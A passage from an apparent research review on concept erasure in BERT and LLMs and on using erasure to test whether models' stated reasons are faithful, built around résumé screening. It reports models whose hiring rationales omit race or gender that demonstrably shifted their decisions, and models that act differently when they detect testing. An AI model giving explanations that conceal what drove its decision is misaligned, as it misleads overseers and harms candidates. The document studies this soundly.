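| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than erasing the concept for two of the three concepts. Fine part of speech had passed this control in 2020, but this time INLP needed more rounds, and the concept no longer passed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP could not establish a causal link in these cases.

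The random control also removed more than INLP did. For dependency labels, INLP removed 779 directions by the usual count, but many overlapped, so the number of independent dimensions in the test data fell by only 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions hardly ever overlap like this, so 779 of them cover all 768 dimensions and leave nothing. A fair control would have to remove only as many independent dimensions as INLP did. Without one, this result is weak evidence either way.

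Mean projection and LEACE pass the test for all three concepts, and removing the same number of random directions has almost no effect. These results are stronger evidence than the original experiment that BERT uses part of speech and grammatical role, but the estimated effect is much smaller. Erasing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in 2020. In the repeat, the drop was 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

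Some of the difference must come from INLP damaging other information. The gentler methods may also have left traces that BERT could still use. After LEACE, a new probe identified dependency labels with 14.3 percent accuracy, slightly above the 11.4 percent from always guessing the most common label. These experiments give good evidence that BERT relied on part of speech, but only a rough idea of how much. The pattern across kinds of words was more consistent between methods. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with both mean projection and LEACE, while accuracy on verbs didn't fall.

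Restoring the labels was a lenient check. BERT's accuracy was 8.7 percent after INLP erased the dependency labels. It was 87.1 percent with the labels restored and the output layer retrained, even though only 110 independent dimensions remained. Forty-one labels are too few to distinguish thousands of words, so the new output layer must have learned to get most of its information from those dimensions. Accuracy recovered to nearly 97 percent after mean projection and LEACE, which fits the view that they remove less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs on one model and three grammatical concepts, though they say other runs gave similar results.

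### One layer at a time, and every layer at once

Elazar and colleagues also erased concepts at earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers. When BERT could see the word it was predicting, erasing coarse part of speech hurt accuracy most at layer 11, where it fell 41 points below the random control. When the word was masked, the largest drops came at layers 3 and 12.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated this experiment for words that BERT could see. Erasing part of speech with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the effect was greatest at layer 6, so someone who used only INLP would have concluded that BERT depends on part of speech in the middle of the network. Elazar and colleagues also used INLP but found the greatest effect at layer 11, possibly because they used a different control. They subtracted the effect of removing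 as many random directions as INLP had removed, whereas the random control in *LEACE* removed only 18 dimensions, compared with INLP's 360.

If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers may recover it from elsewhere. Concept scrubbing is meant to prevent this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn. INLP is too destructive for this, and Belrose and colleagues write that applying it to many layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

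They used LEACE to scrub part of speech from seven models, fitting the edits on about four million tokens of text and testing them on about four million more. Besides LLaMA 7B, they tested two larger LLaMA models, whose losses rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte and from 0.62 to 1.96. The other four were Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind. The smallest Pythia model's loss rose from 0.90 to 2.79, and the largest's rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Scrubbing random subspaces of the same size never raised a model's loss by more than 0.09.

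All seven models therefore appear to depend heavily on part of speech. However, three of the four scrubbed Pythia models had a higher loss than 2.66, the loss from predicting tokens in the same text from their frequencies alone. Losing one kind of information should not make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context. Some of the increase in loss probably came from hidden states so unusual that the later layers could no longer process them properly. Removing random subspaces of the same size didn't have this effect, perhaps because they carry less of what the model uses, so that control doesn't rule out this explanation.

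Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, to see whether scrubbing changes a model's behaviour in the ways people would expect. A candidate's gender is one such concept.

### What a drop establishes

A drop in accuracy well below both the original and the random control is evidence that the model relied on the erased information at the layer and position of the edit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim precise with a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one.

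Concept erasure can be treated as a form of ablation, like neuroscience studies that infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. The causal model for this has three variables: the input X, a switch Z that indicates whether the concept has been erased, and the output Y. When Z is 0, Y is the network's normal output. When Z is 1, Y is degraded for a specified set of inputs and normal for all others. The erasure succeeds if the real network behaves this way.

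Under their definition, a researcher must say which behaviour should get worse, and any other change is a failure. If the erased concept is part of speech, the model might be expected to make errors on "and" and "the" but not on the choice between two equally suitable nouns. In the résumé example, erasing gender could change the hiring decision but shouldn't change the model's count of the candidate's years of experience.

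The causal model has a variable for whether the concept is present, but none for the concept itself. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how. For example, if removing gender lowers the probability of "no" from 0.80 to 0.74, the test does not show whether the candidate's gender counted against her directly or whether the model processed a gap in her work history differently because she is a woman.

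Erasure also leaves some doubt about exactly what the network was using. Elazar and colleagues advise treating the erased information as an approximation of the concept, because a classifier can pick up anything that correlates with the labels. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls this the correlational failure mode of linear erasure. It proposes measuring the information in a subspace as if its contents varied independently of the rest of the hidden state, although in ordinary text they do not.

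### When nothing changes

An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on the concept than a changed answer is evidence that it did.

Testing only the last layer would have missed the effects of erasing phrase markers. Erasing them there did no harm, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used them earlier. With the words hidden, erasing phrase starts had its largest effects at layers 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends had its largest effect at layer 6.

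The edit can also target the wrong encoding. Lasri and colleagues tested BERT on a task that requires grammatical number, choosing "goes" or "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". The correct choice depends on "boy" being singular. BERT does well at such sentences, so it must use number somewhere. Lasri and colleagues found that it stores number in one subspace for nouns and in a separate one for verbs. The information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words. Someone who learned a number direction from nouns and erased it at the verb might therefore see no change in BERT's answers, even though the task depends on number.

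Erasure may be incomplete even when it is applied in the right place. On the same kind of task, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to check edits to BERT's last layer. They scored each edit for completeness from 0 to 1. An erasure scores 1 if the probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural afterwards. INLP scored about 0.33 and RLACE 0.30. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves singular hidden states to the plural side and plural ones to the singular side, so it scores 1 if the probe assigns all the probability to the opposite grammatical number afterwards. It scored 1.00 and cut BERT's accuracy on the task from 98.6 percent to nearly zero.

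These scores probably understate how well erasure works. Canby and colleagues did not retrain their probes after the edit, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probes had not been trained on hidden states like the erased ones. Even so, the result for AlterRep suggests that when erasure changes nothing, it is useful to swap the concept for its opposite and check whether the answer changes.

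Finally, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that ablations systematically miss causes when a network has more than one way of reaching the same answer. If two components are each enough to produce an output, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Sometimes the second component becomes active only when the first is gone. Researchers have found attention components that behave this way and call them backup heads. In the résumé example, the candidate's name and her volunteering record might each be enough to produce the rejection, so an edit only at the position of the name would leave the answer at "no". To find the second cause, a researcher has to erase both at once, and this larger edit is more likely to remove something else.

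## How is one test built that covers both the answer and the explanation?

Amnesic probing measures how an answer changes when a model loses a concept. An explanation is also text that the model produces, so researchers can test it in the same way. They erase gender, ask the model to explain its decision, and compare how often the explanations cite gender with and without the edit. The results are hard to interpret, because one edit can change the answer and the explanation for different reasons. (Researchers can also work in the other direction, as Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) do in *NeuroFaith*, and start from the concepts that an explanation cites.)

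### Preparing the edit

Researchers first need labelled examples of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers also have to decide which values the concept can take. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) treats gender in word vectors as two classes in one test and as three in another. For résumés, a third class could hold those that give no clue to the candidate's gender.

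The résumés used to fit the eraser should be different from those in the test, because a new linear probe is bound to fail on the examples used to fit LEACE, whether or not the edit works on other résumés. If each résumé has a man's and a woman's version, both should go into the same part of the data. Eftekharizadeh uses three parts: one for developing the method, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for the final test, which is analysed only once. A formula assigns each item to a part based on its identifier, so nobody can choose where it goes. Eftekharizadeh chooses the layer by how well a concept can be read there, not by how much the edit changes the output, because the largest effect among many layers may be largest by chance.

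Next, researchers check the erasure by training new probes on edited hidden states from résumés not used to fit the eraser. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses both linear and nonlinear probes. If the edit also covers the question "why?" and the explanation, researchers need to check those positions separately, because an eraser fitted on résumé tokens may not work on them.

Finally, researchers repeat every measurement with control directions, and Eftekharizadeh uses two kinds. One is a random direction, drawn to match how the hidden states normally vary. The other comes from shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole fitting procedure, so it reflects everything about the method except the concept. If erasing gender narrows a gap between women and men by 9 percentage points, and erasing a shuffled-label direction narrows it by 2, only the other 7 points are evidence about gender. Eftekharizadeh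 also reports how much each edit removed, because ablation can remove much more along one direction than along another, even if both have length 1.

### Four runs

Researchers can erase gender in the answer pass, in the explanation pass, in both, or in neither.

| Run | Answer pass | Explanation pass | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Gender intact | Gender intact | The normal answers and mention rate |
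| Answer only | Gender erased | Gender intact | How much the answers rely on gender, and how the explanations change when the answers do |
| Explanation only | Answers copied from the no-edit run | Gender erased | How much the explanations depend on gender when the answers cannot change |
| Both | Gender erased | Gender erased | The combined effect |

In the answer-only run, the researcher erases gender while the model answers, then has the model explain its new answer with the full résumé available. In the explanation-only run, the researcher writes the original answer into the conversation and erases gender only while the model explains it. Eftekharizadeh holds the answer fixed this way in an experiment on misleading expert opinions.

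*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes the structure behind this design with two equations:

Y = f(X, U_Y) and Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

Here X is the prompt, Y is the answer, Z is the explanation, and the U terms stand for hidden factors, including chance. The explanation depends on both the prompt and the answer, so an edit can change it through either one. The answer-only run changes Y and leaves the explanation pass otherwise untouched. The explanation-only run keeps Y fixed and changes how the model processes X.

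If erasing gender doesn't change the answer for a résumé, the explanation pass in the answer-only run receives the same text as in the no-edit run and does the same computation. Apart from chance variation in sampled text, only the explanations of changed answers can differ. If 6 percent of answers change, the mention rates in the two runs can therefore differ by at most 6 percentage points. The same limit applies between the explanation-only run and the run with both edits, since they too differ only in the answers.

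In a related experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*) had a model answer a question directly in one pass and after a chain of thought in another. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many features with only a few active at a time, to find the features active in both passes, and removed those features from each pass separately. This lowered the probability of the answer in each pass by much more than removing the same number of other active features. Some of the shared features that mattered did not appear in the written reasoning.

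### Stored states and reprocessed text

The runs only work as described if the researcher controls what carries over from the answer pass to the explanation pass. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states for the résumé don't depend on later text. At each layer, the model computes vectors called keys and values from these hidden states, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. Software usually stores these vectors in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them.

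Before asking "why?", the researcher can either keep this cache or send the whole conversation to the model again. If the model reprocesses the text without the edit, it recomputes the résumé's hidden states from the original words, which restores the gender information. The answer is then the only remaining trace of the edit, as the answer-only run requires.

If the researcher keeps the key-value cache from the answer pass, the explanation pass reads stored states from which gender is missing. The experiment then counts as editing both passes, even if the researcher turned the edit off before asking for the explanation. The edit also has to start early in the network. Erasing gender at layer 20 doesn't change the keys and values stored at lower layers, so the explanation pass can still read gender from them.

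The choice also affects how to judge an explanation. In the answer-only run, the model may cite gender as a reason for an answer it computed without gender. This false citation is weak evidence that the model's explanations are normally unfaithful, because the explanation pass had no means of detecting the edit. Stored states give a fairer test because they carry traces of the edited computation.

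Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed in *Latent Introspection* that such traces can influence what a model says later. They added concepts instead of removing them. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed first exchange, they injected a vector for a concept, such as "love", into the hidden states of its middle layers. They then removed the vector, kept the cache, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document on how a model could detect this, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

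But without the document, the probabilities were only 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The stored states still contained the change, but it hardly affected the reply. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also cautions that an edit's effects can persist in the cache without the model recognising them. An unchanged explanation therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the edited states.

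### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model screens 1,000 résumés, each in a man's and a woman's version, so it gives 2,000 answers and 2,000 explanations. The gap is the percentage of men's versions that the model selects for an interview minus the percentage of women's versions it selects. "Before" is the run without edits, and "after" is the run with both edits.

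| What changes | Gap before | Gap after | Mention rate before | Mention rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap | 10 points | 1 point | 2% | 2% |
| Only the mentions | 0 points | 0 points | 40% | 5% |
| Both | 10 points | 1 point | 40% | 5% |

If only the gap changes, the most natural conclusion is that the answers relied on gender and the explanations almost always left it out. In the two-by-two table of reliance and mention, this is omission. The evidence is the change in the gap and the 2 percent mention rate before the edit. The steady mention rate adds little, because it could not have fallen by more than 2 points and the explanation pass might use gender without naming it.

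The gap could also have closed because the edit damaged the model. Suppose the interview rates were 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women. If they become 26 and 25 percent, the edit has closed most of the gap and barely changed the overall rate. If they become 50 and 49 percent, the model may be answering at random. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) reports a similar problem. In a task with two possible answers, adding random noise to the vectors for the important words made the model give both answers similar probabilities, whereas replacing the words with sensible alternatives made it switch answers. A closed gap is therefore better evidence if the model can still tell strong résumés from weak ones.

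If erasure changes only the mentions, the explanations seem to cite a factor that made no difference, which is false citation. But the gap is an average, so it can be zero because effects on individual candidates cancel out. The model might mark women down for career breaks and mark them up when they apply for jobs that few women do. Erasing gender would then remove both effects and change many individual answers, but the gap would stay at zero. Researchers therefore need to count changed answers, and preferably compare probabilities too.

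Suppose erasing gender changed none of the answers. Gender then had no effect on them, but the rate at which the explanations mentioned it still fell by 35 points. A fall in mentions after erasure is therefore not enough to show that the mentions were accurate.

### When the answer and the explanation change together

If erasing gender changes both the answers and the explanations, that may not be enough to show that the explanations were faithful, meaning that the model relied on gender and its explanations cited it.

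A researcher has to check whether the explanations cite gender more often where it had a larger effect on the answer. Totals can't show this, because the explanations that cite gender may be for candidates where it had little effect. Of the 2,000 explanations, 800 cite gender before the edit. If erasing gender changes 120 answers, at least 680 explanations cite gender for an answer that would have been the same without it. Some of these explanations may still be right, because gender could have made an answer more likely without deciding it.

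Even if they do, two other accounts fit the totals equally well. The explanations may have changed only because the answers did. For example, the model may tend to mention gender when it explains why it rejected a woman, and it may reject fewer women after the edit. Or the edit may have left the model unable to talk about gender at all, whatever it had relied on.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that an edit can directly change what a model talks about. Shifting the hidden states along a direction for "this is a test" made several models remark more often that someone was testing them. Strong edits also did general damage, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. An empty explanation doesn't mention gender, so this damage can look like a successful result.

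The four runs lead to different predictions for the mention rate. The last column describes a variant of the explanation-only run, in which the researcher erases gender from the résumé's hidden states but not from those at the positions where the model writes its explanation.

| Why mentions fell from 40% to 5% | Answer only | Explanation only | Both | Explanation only, résumé positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
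| The answers changed | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| The model could no longer talk about gender | 40% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| The explanations drew on the candidate's gender | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The explanation-only run tests whether changed answers caused the fall in the mention rate. It keeps the answers the same as before, so if the rate still falls, something else is responsible. In this example, it is clear even without this run that most of the fall had another cause. Only 6 percent of the answers changed, so they can account for at most 6 of the 35 points.

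Real results will usually be mixed. Suppose the mention rates are 40 percent with no edit, 36 percent in the answer-only run, 8 percent in the explanation-only run and 5 percent with both edits. Changing the answers alone lowers the rate by 4 points, and erasing gender from the explanation pass alone lowers it by 32. Both edits together lower it by 35 points, one less than the sum, so the two effects overlap slightly.

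It is harder to tell whether a model has lost the candidate's gender or the ability to talk about gender. Either loss would lower the mention rate in the ordinary explanation-only run. If the rate falls in the answer-only run, an inability to discuss gender can't be the cause, because that run leaves the explanation pass intact. If it falls only in the explanation-only run, the researcher needs the variant in the last column, where the edit covers only the résumé. If the rate still falls, the model has kept the hidden states it uses to write about gender and has lost only the information about this candidate.

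A direct check is to ask the edited model about gender in other contexts. For example, it could read about a manager who rejected someone for being a woman and then explain the manager's decision. If it can't, the edit has removed more than the one candidate's gender. A successful erasure should make it hard for the model to identify the gender of the candidate in the résumé, so asking for that isn't a useful check of ability.

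Holding the answer fixed also has a drawback, because the edited model may have to explain an answer it would not have given. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, reply with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When the researchers added the word's concept to the hidden states before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Adding a different word's concept served as a control, and adding the right concept only after the reply did not have the same effect.

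The reply was the same in each case, so the edit must have changed the model's account of the reply through something other than the reply itself. But the experiment also shows that a model may generate text disowning an answer that doesn't fit its earlier hidden states. In the hiring example, researchers can reduce this problem by separately analysing the 1,880 cases where the answer stays the same after the edit.

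Seeing the answer and the explanation change together can also mislead in less artificial settings. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a question would change if someone removed a hint. They then copied hidden states between prompts and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the prediction. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the model used much of the same information for both. However, the correlation was still 0.527 in a comparison model whose predictions matched its current behaviour less well than its behaviour before training. We should therefore expect the answer and the prediction to shift together to some extent even when a model's account of itself is out of date.

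Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that one edit made a reasoning model remark less often that it was being tested and also refuse fewer requests. The loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals, so the edit affected the two largely by separate routes. As a control, they edited random neurons in the same layers. They also applied the edit while the model processed text that had already been written, and a probe's score for awareness of being tested still fell. If the probe measured what they intended, the edit apparently did more than stop the model from writing the remarks.

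Suppose the mention rate falls in the explanation-only run and still falls when the edit covers only the résumé, while erasing control directions has little effect. This is good evidence that the model used the candidate's gender when writing its explanations. It doesn't show that the explanations describe how the model decided, because the model could have taken gender straight from the résumé during the explanation pass.

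### Counting mentions

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as a mention. A detector that searches for "she", "woman" and "gender" would wrongly count "She has limited experience". It would also count "I did not consider her gender", which denies that gender mattered.

Erasure makes this problem worse. If the edited model writes "they" where it used to write "she", a keyword count falls even though the model still gives the same reasons. The appendix to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) identifies similar errors in studies that put hints about the answer into a question. A model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently, or restate it to reject it.

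Many researchers therefore ask another language model to judge the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) first applies keyword patterns, then uses a panel of three models to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. But judges make mistakes too. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the judge agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time and often missed real acknowledgements.

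*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three scoring methods on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Keyword patterns classed 74.4 percent of the reasoning texts as acknowledging the hint. Keyword patterns followed by a panel of judges gave 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason, gave 69.7 percent. The methods disagreed most over hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion, where patterns plus the panel counted 97.3 percent as acknowledgements and Sonnet counted 53.9 percent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by one method and seventh by the other.

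For an erasure test, this means that the scoring method has to stay the same across all four runs, and that its errors need measuring. If a detector catches a share s of real citations and wrongly flags a share f of the other explanations, then a true mention rate p appears as

s·p + f·(1 − p)

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.02, a true fall from 40 to 5 percent appears as a fall from 33.2 to 5.9 percent, which the test still detects. Low rates are less reliable, because the same detector reports a mention rate of 2 percent even when no explanation cites gender. The steady 2 percent in the constructed example could therefore be entirely detector errors. The formula also assumes that s and f are the same before and after the edit, which is doubtful if the edit changes the model's wording.

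Reading the explanations by hand is the best check. For one model, Eftekharizadeh read all 41 explanations a detector had flagged and found that 35 were genuine. A search for missed mentions across 8,464 explanations from four models found eight. In seven of those, the 48-token limit cut off the explanation just before the word the detector would have matched. A longer limit would probably have helped more than a better word list.

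Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, can hide small effects even when the scoring is perfect. Suppose that after "I rejected her because of her", the word "limited" has a probability of 0.50, and erasure lowers the probability of "gender" from 0.30 to 0.12. The model writes "limited" both times, so the mention rate doesn't change. For this reason, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements on greedily written explanations in one of Eftekharizadeh's tests were exactly zero, even though the edit may have had an effect.

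Researchers can sample many explanations for each résumé, so that a shift in probability would show up as a shift in the mention rate. They can also measure the probabilities directly, as Eftekharizadeh does just before the explanation begins. This can detect very small effects, but a shift in the probability of one token doesn't show that a reader would see a different explanation.

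## Does removing gender or race change decisions whose stated reasons leave them out?

Karvonen and Marks have come closest to testing this. They found gaps between how résumé-screening models treated Black and White candidates, and women and men, that the models' stated reasons never acknowledged. They also closed gaps of the same kind by editing activations, but in a different set of models from the ones whose rationales they read. Together, the results therefore don't directly show that removing race or gender changes decisions whose stated reasons leave them out.

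### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

The experiment used up to 120 real résumés from IT workers. Each résumé came in versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions meant to prevent bias.

The instructions seemed to work in this simple setting. The racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, stayed below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to nearly 12 points. Where such gaps emerged, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's page made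 little difference.

Closed models behaved similarly. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first made the gaps disappear, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

Asking a model for a rationale can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Tan and colleagues compared 18 models with and without such a request, and found that bias fell in some and rose in others. A gap between groups in bare yes-or-no answers is therefore not enough to show that a model's rationale leaves out gender or race as a reason, because the gap might disappear when the model has to give reasons. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by searching only rationales from conditions that had a statistically significant gap.

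### What the rationales said

Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any rationale from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet that mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at greater length. It selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and changing the name and pronouns changed its decision for 63 résumés. None of its reasoning in those cases acknowledged race or gender either. In all, they examined more than 1,000 responses from the closed models. If the 63 cases were independent and the search missed no mentions, those cases alone would make it unlikely that the model mentions race or gender in more than about 5 percent of such decisions.

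In one pair of responses, Claude cited the same strengths and concerns but reached different decisions. It read the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). Both times it praised about 20 years of experience and an engineering degree, but worried about a military background and an unpolished résumé. It concluded that Williams's skills would transfer and that she deserved an interview, but that the same concerns might keep Baker out of the top tier.

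The 63 flips don't each prove that a rationale left out race or gender, because some may have come from chance or from a particular name. The Williams and Baker pair differs in both race and gender, so it can't show which one mattered. The evidence is stronger for the group as a whole, where race and gender shifted the interview rates and none of the rationales mentioned that influence.

The stated reasons do sometimes mention gender or race, though. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for omissions and ran it on résumés from the same source. One language model proposed concepts that might matter and rewrote each résumé to add or remove them. The pipeline then checked whether the decisions changed and whether the reasoning cited the concept. It counted a concept as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases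 where the decision flipped.

By this standard, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had an unmentioned preference for Black candidates or Black-sounding names. The effects ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points. But for six of the seven models, the pipeline set aside one version of the race test because the models mentioned race too often in their reasoning. GPT-4.1 was one of those six, but it also showed an unmentioned effect of 3.4 points in a test that concerned only the racial association of the name. So whether a model omits race can depend on how the résumé signals it.

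Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open model. One concept related to race came up in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But a response can mention race without disclosing that it influenced the decision. On loan applications, Grok's responses described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and Arcuschin and colleagues accept that their detector sometimes mistook such remarks for citing the concept as a reason. If race did influence those decisions, the pipeline would have missed it, even though the stated reasoning denied that influence.

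*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* scored 11 kinds of bias separately in the reasoning and final output of five models, instead of counting explicit mentions. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was mostly below 0.6, so even the overall bias of the reasoning is an imperfect guide to the bias of the answers.

### What the edit did to the decisions

Karvonen and Marks used their midpoint edit on four open models because outsiders can't edit a closed model's activations. The edit sets the activations along a concept's direction halfway between the two groups. They derived one direction for race and one for gender from synthetic decision scenarios, such as hiring and credit applications, and applied the edit at every layer and token position while each model screened the real résumés.

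The table gives their results with Meta's description in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive ones favour Black candidates or women. MMLU is the general knowledge test.

| Model | Racial gap, before → after | Gender gap, before → after | Interview rate (%), before → after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 79.6 → 79.3 | −0.5 |
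| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 53.5 → 67.0 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 83.1 → 86.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 39.7 → 32.9 | −0.1 |

Across all the settings tested, the average gap after the edit was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The small losses on MMLU make it unlikely that the gaps closed because the models had stopped working. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to remove, the edit also changed the average interview rate by at most 1.8 points.

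The edit changed the overall selection rate much more in the realistic setting, by 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting the bias, but that doesn't seem to explain them fully. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B selected 48 percent of White candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates. Correcting the bias should put both groups somewhere between those rates, but both ended up at 67 percent. In Mistral, both groups ended up slightly below the original rate for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks report no control directions, so it is unclear how much of these shifts any edit would cause.

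The averages also hide larger gaps under individual instructions, which matter because a company would use one prompt, not the average of four. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, more than the 3.6 points before the edit. Under another, it favoured men by 3.2 points. With 222 decisions for each gender, a gap of 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 decisions, so some of it may be noise.

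Despite these problems, the results are good evidence that the open models' decisions relied on something along these directions. However, Karvonen and Marks searched only the closed models' rationales, so they did not test whether the four open models leave race and gender out of their reasons. They also report no comparison of any model's rationales before and after the edit, so whether erasing the two concepts would change the open models' stated reasons is also untested.

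If the open models never mention race, erasure can't make them mention it less often, so a better test would compare the other reasons they give. Suppose an open model held an unpolished résumé against Baker but not against Williams, as Claude did. If race or gender caused that difference, erasing both should make the model treat the flaw the same way for both candidates. If the decisions became equal but the stated concerns still differed, those concerns would have little to do with the decisions.

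In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks used a sparse autoencoder to trace which features affected the answers of models that were reasoning. They found features related to race and gender more clearly when they traced back from about 70 percent of the way through the layers than from the final output. This could mean that the model represents the candidate's demographics internally and then suppresses them in what it writes. But they tested few models, could have run the analysis in many ways, and got inconsistent results when they used it to predict which instructions would fail.

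### When the résumé only implies race

In another version of the hiring test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying the candidate was active in a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). They matched the colleges roughly on academic standing and region. All four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by as much as 7.6 points on average.

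The simplest explanation for the gap between colleges is that the models inferred race from the college and used it much as they used race inferred from a name. They might instead have been responding to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks's main evidence against this is that their edit also worked here, even though the direction for race came from a separate dataset unrelated to these colleges. If the gap had come only from prestige, erasing that direction should have left most of it in place. Instead, Mistral's gap went from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 1 point the other way, and Gemma-3 12B's went from 7.6 to 2.1 the other way.

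That is good evidence but not conclusive, because the direction may also contain things that correlate with race, and Karvonen and Marks accept that they can't isolate racial inference as the only mechanism. The result also makes omission harder to detect, because a model could cite the alumni network as its reason and a search for words about race would find nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their detector, which doesn't count a stand-in for race as a mention of race.

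### A race subspace that did not transfer

An earlier attempt to erase race had mixed results. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave small models short, invented profiles of applicants for university places and jobs. Names signalled race, and the models answered "yes" or "no" without giving reasons. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so the preference for Black candidates in the hiring study does not hold for all language models.

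Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace to find where the model stored race. They copied the part of the hidden state inside the subspace from one applicant to another, and adjusted the subspace until the model decided as if the applicants' names had been swapped. For Gemma 2B, the resulting subspace had 500 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions. On new pairs of applicants, swapping its contents gave the same decision as swapping the names in about 85 percent of cases.

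They then replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias by how much the decision for the same qualifications varied across four racial groups, on a scale from 0 to 50. The average score fell 58 percent for admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and 38 percent for hiring, from 8.55 to 5.31.

Projecting out the whole subspace worked even better for admissions, where the bias score fell to 2.60. For hiring, the score fell to 0, which on its own would suggest perfect fairness, but only because the model rejected everyone. The model also rejected everyone after Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random dimensions.

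The race subspace for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the format of the admissions prompt changed. When the profile was a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging over races cut the acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging reduced the bias, but replacing the entire hidden state with an average did so about as well. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the race subspace in particular was responsible for the bias.

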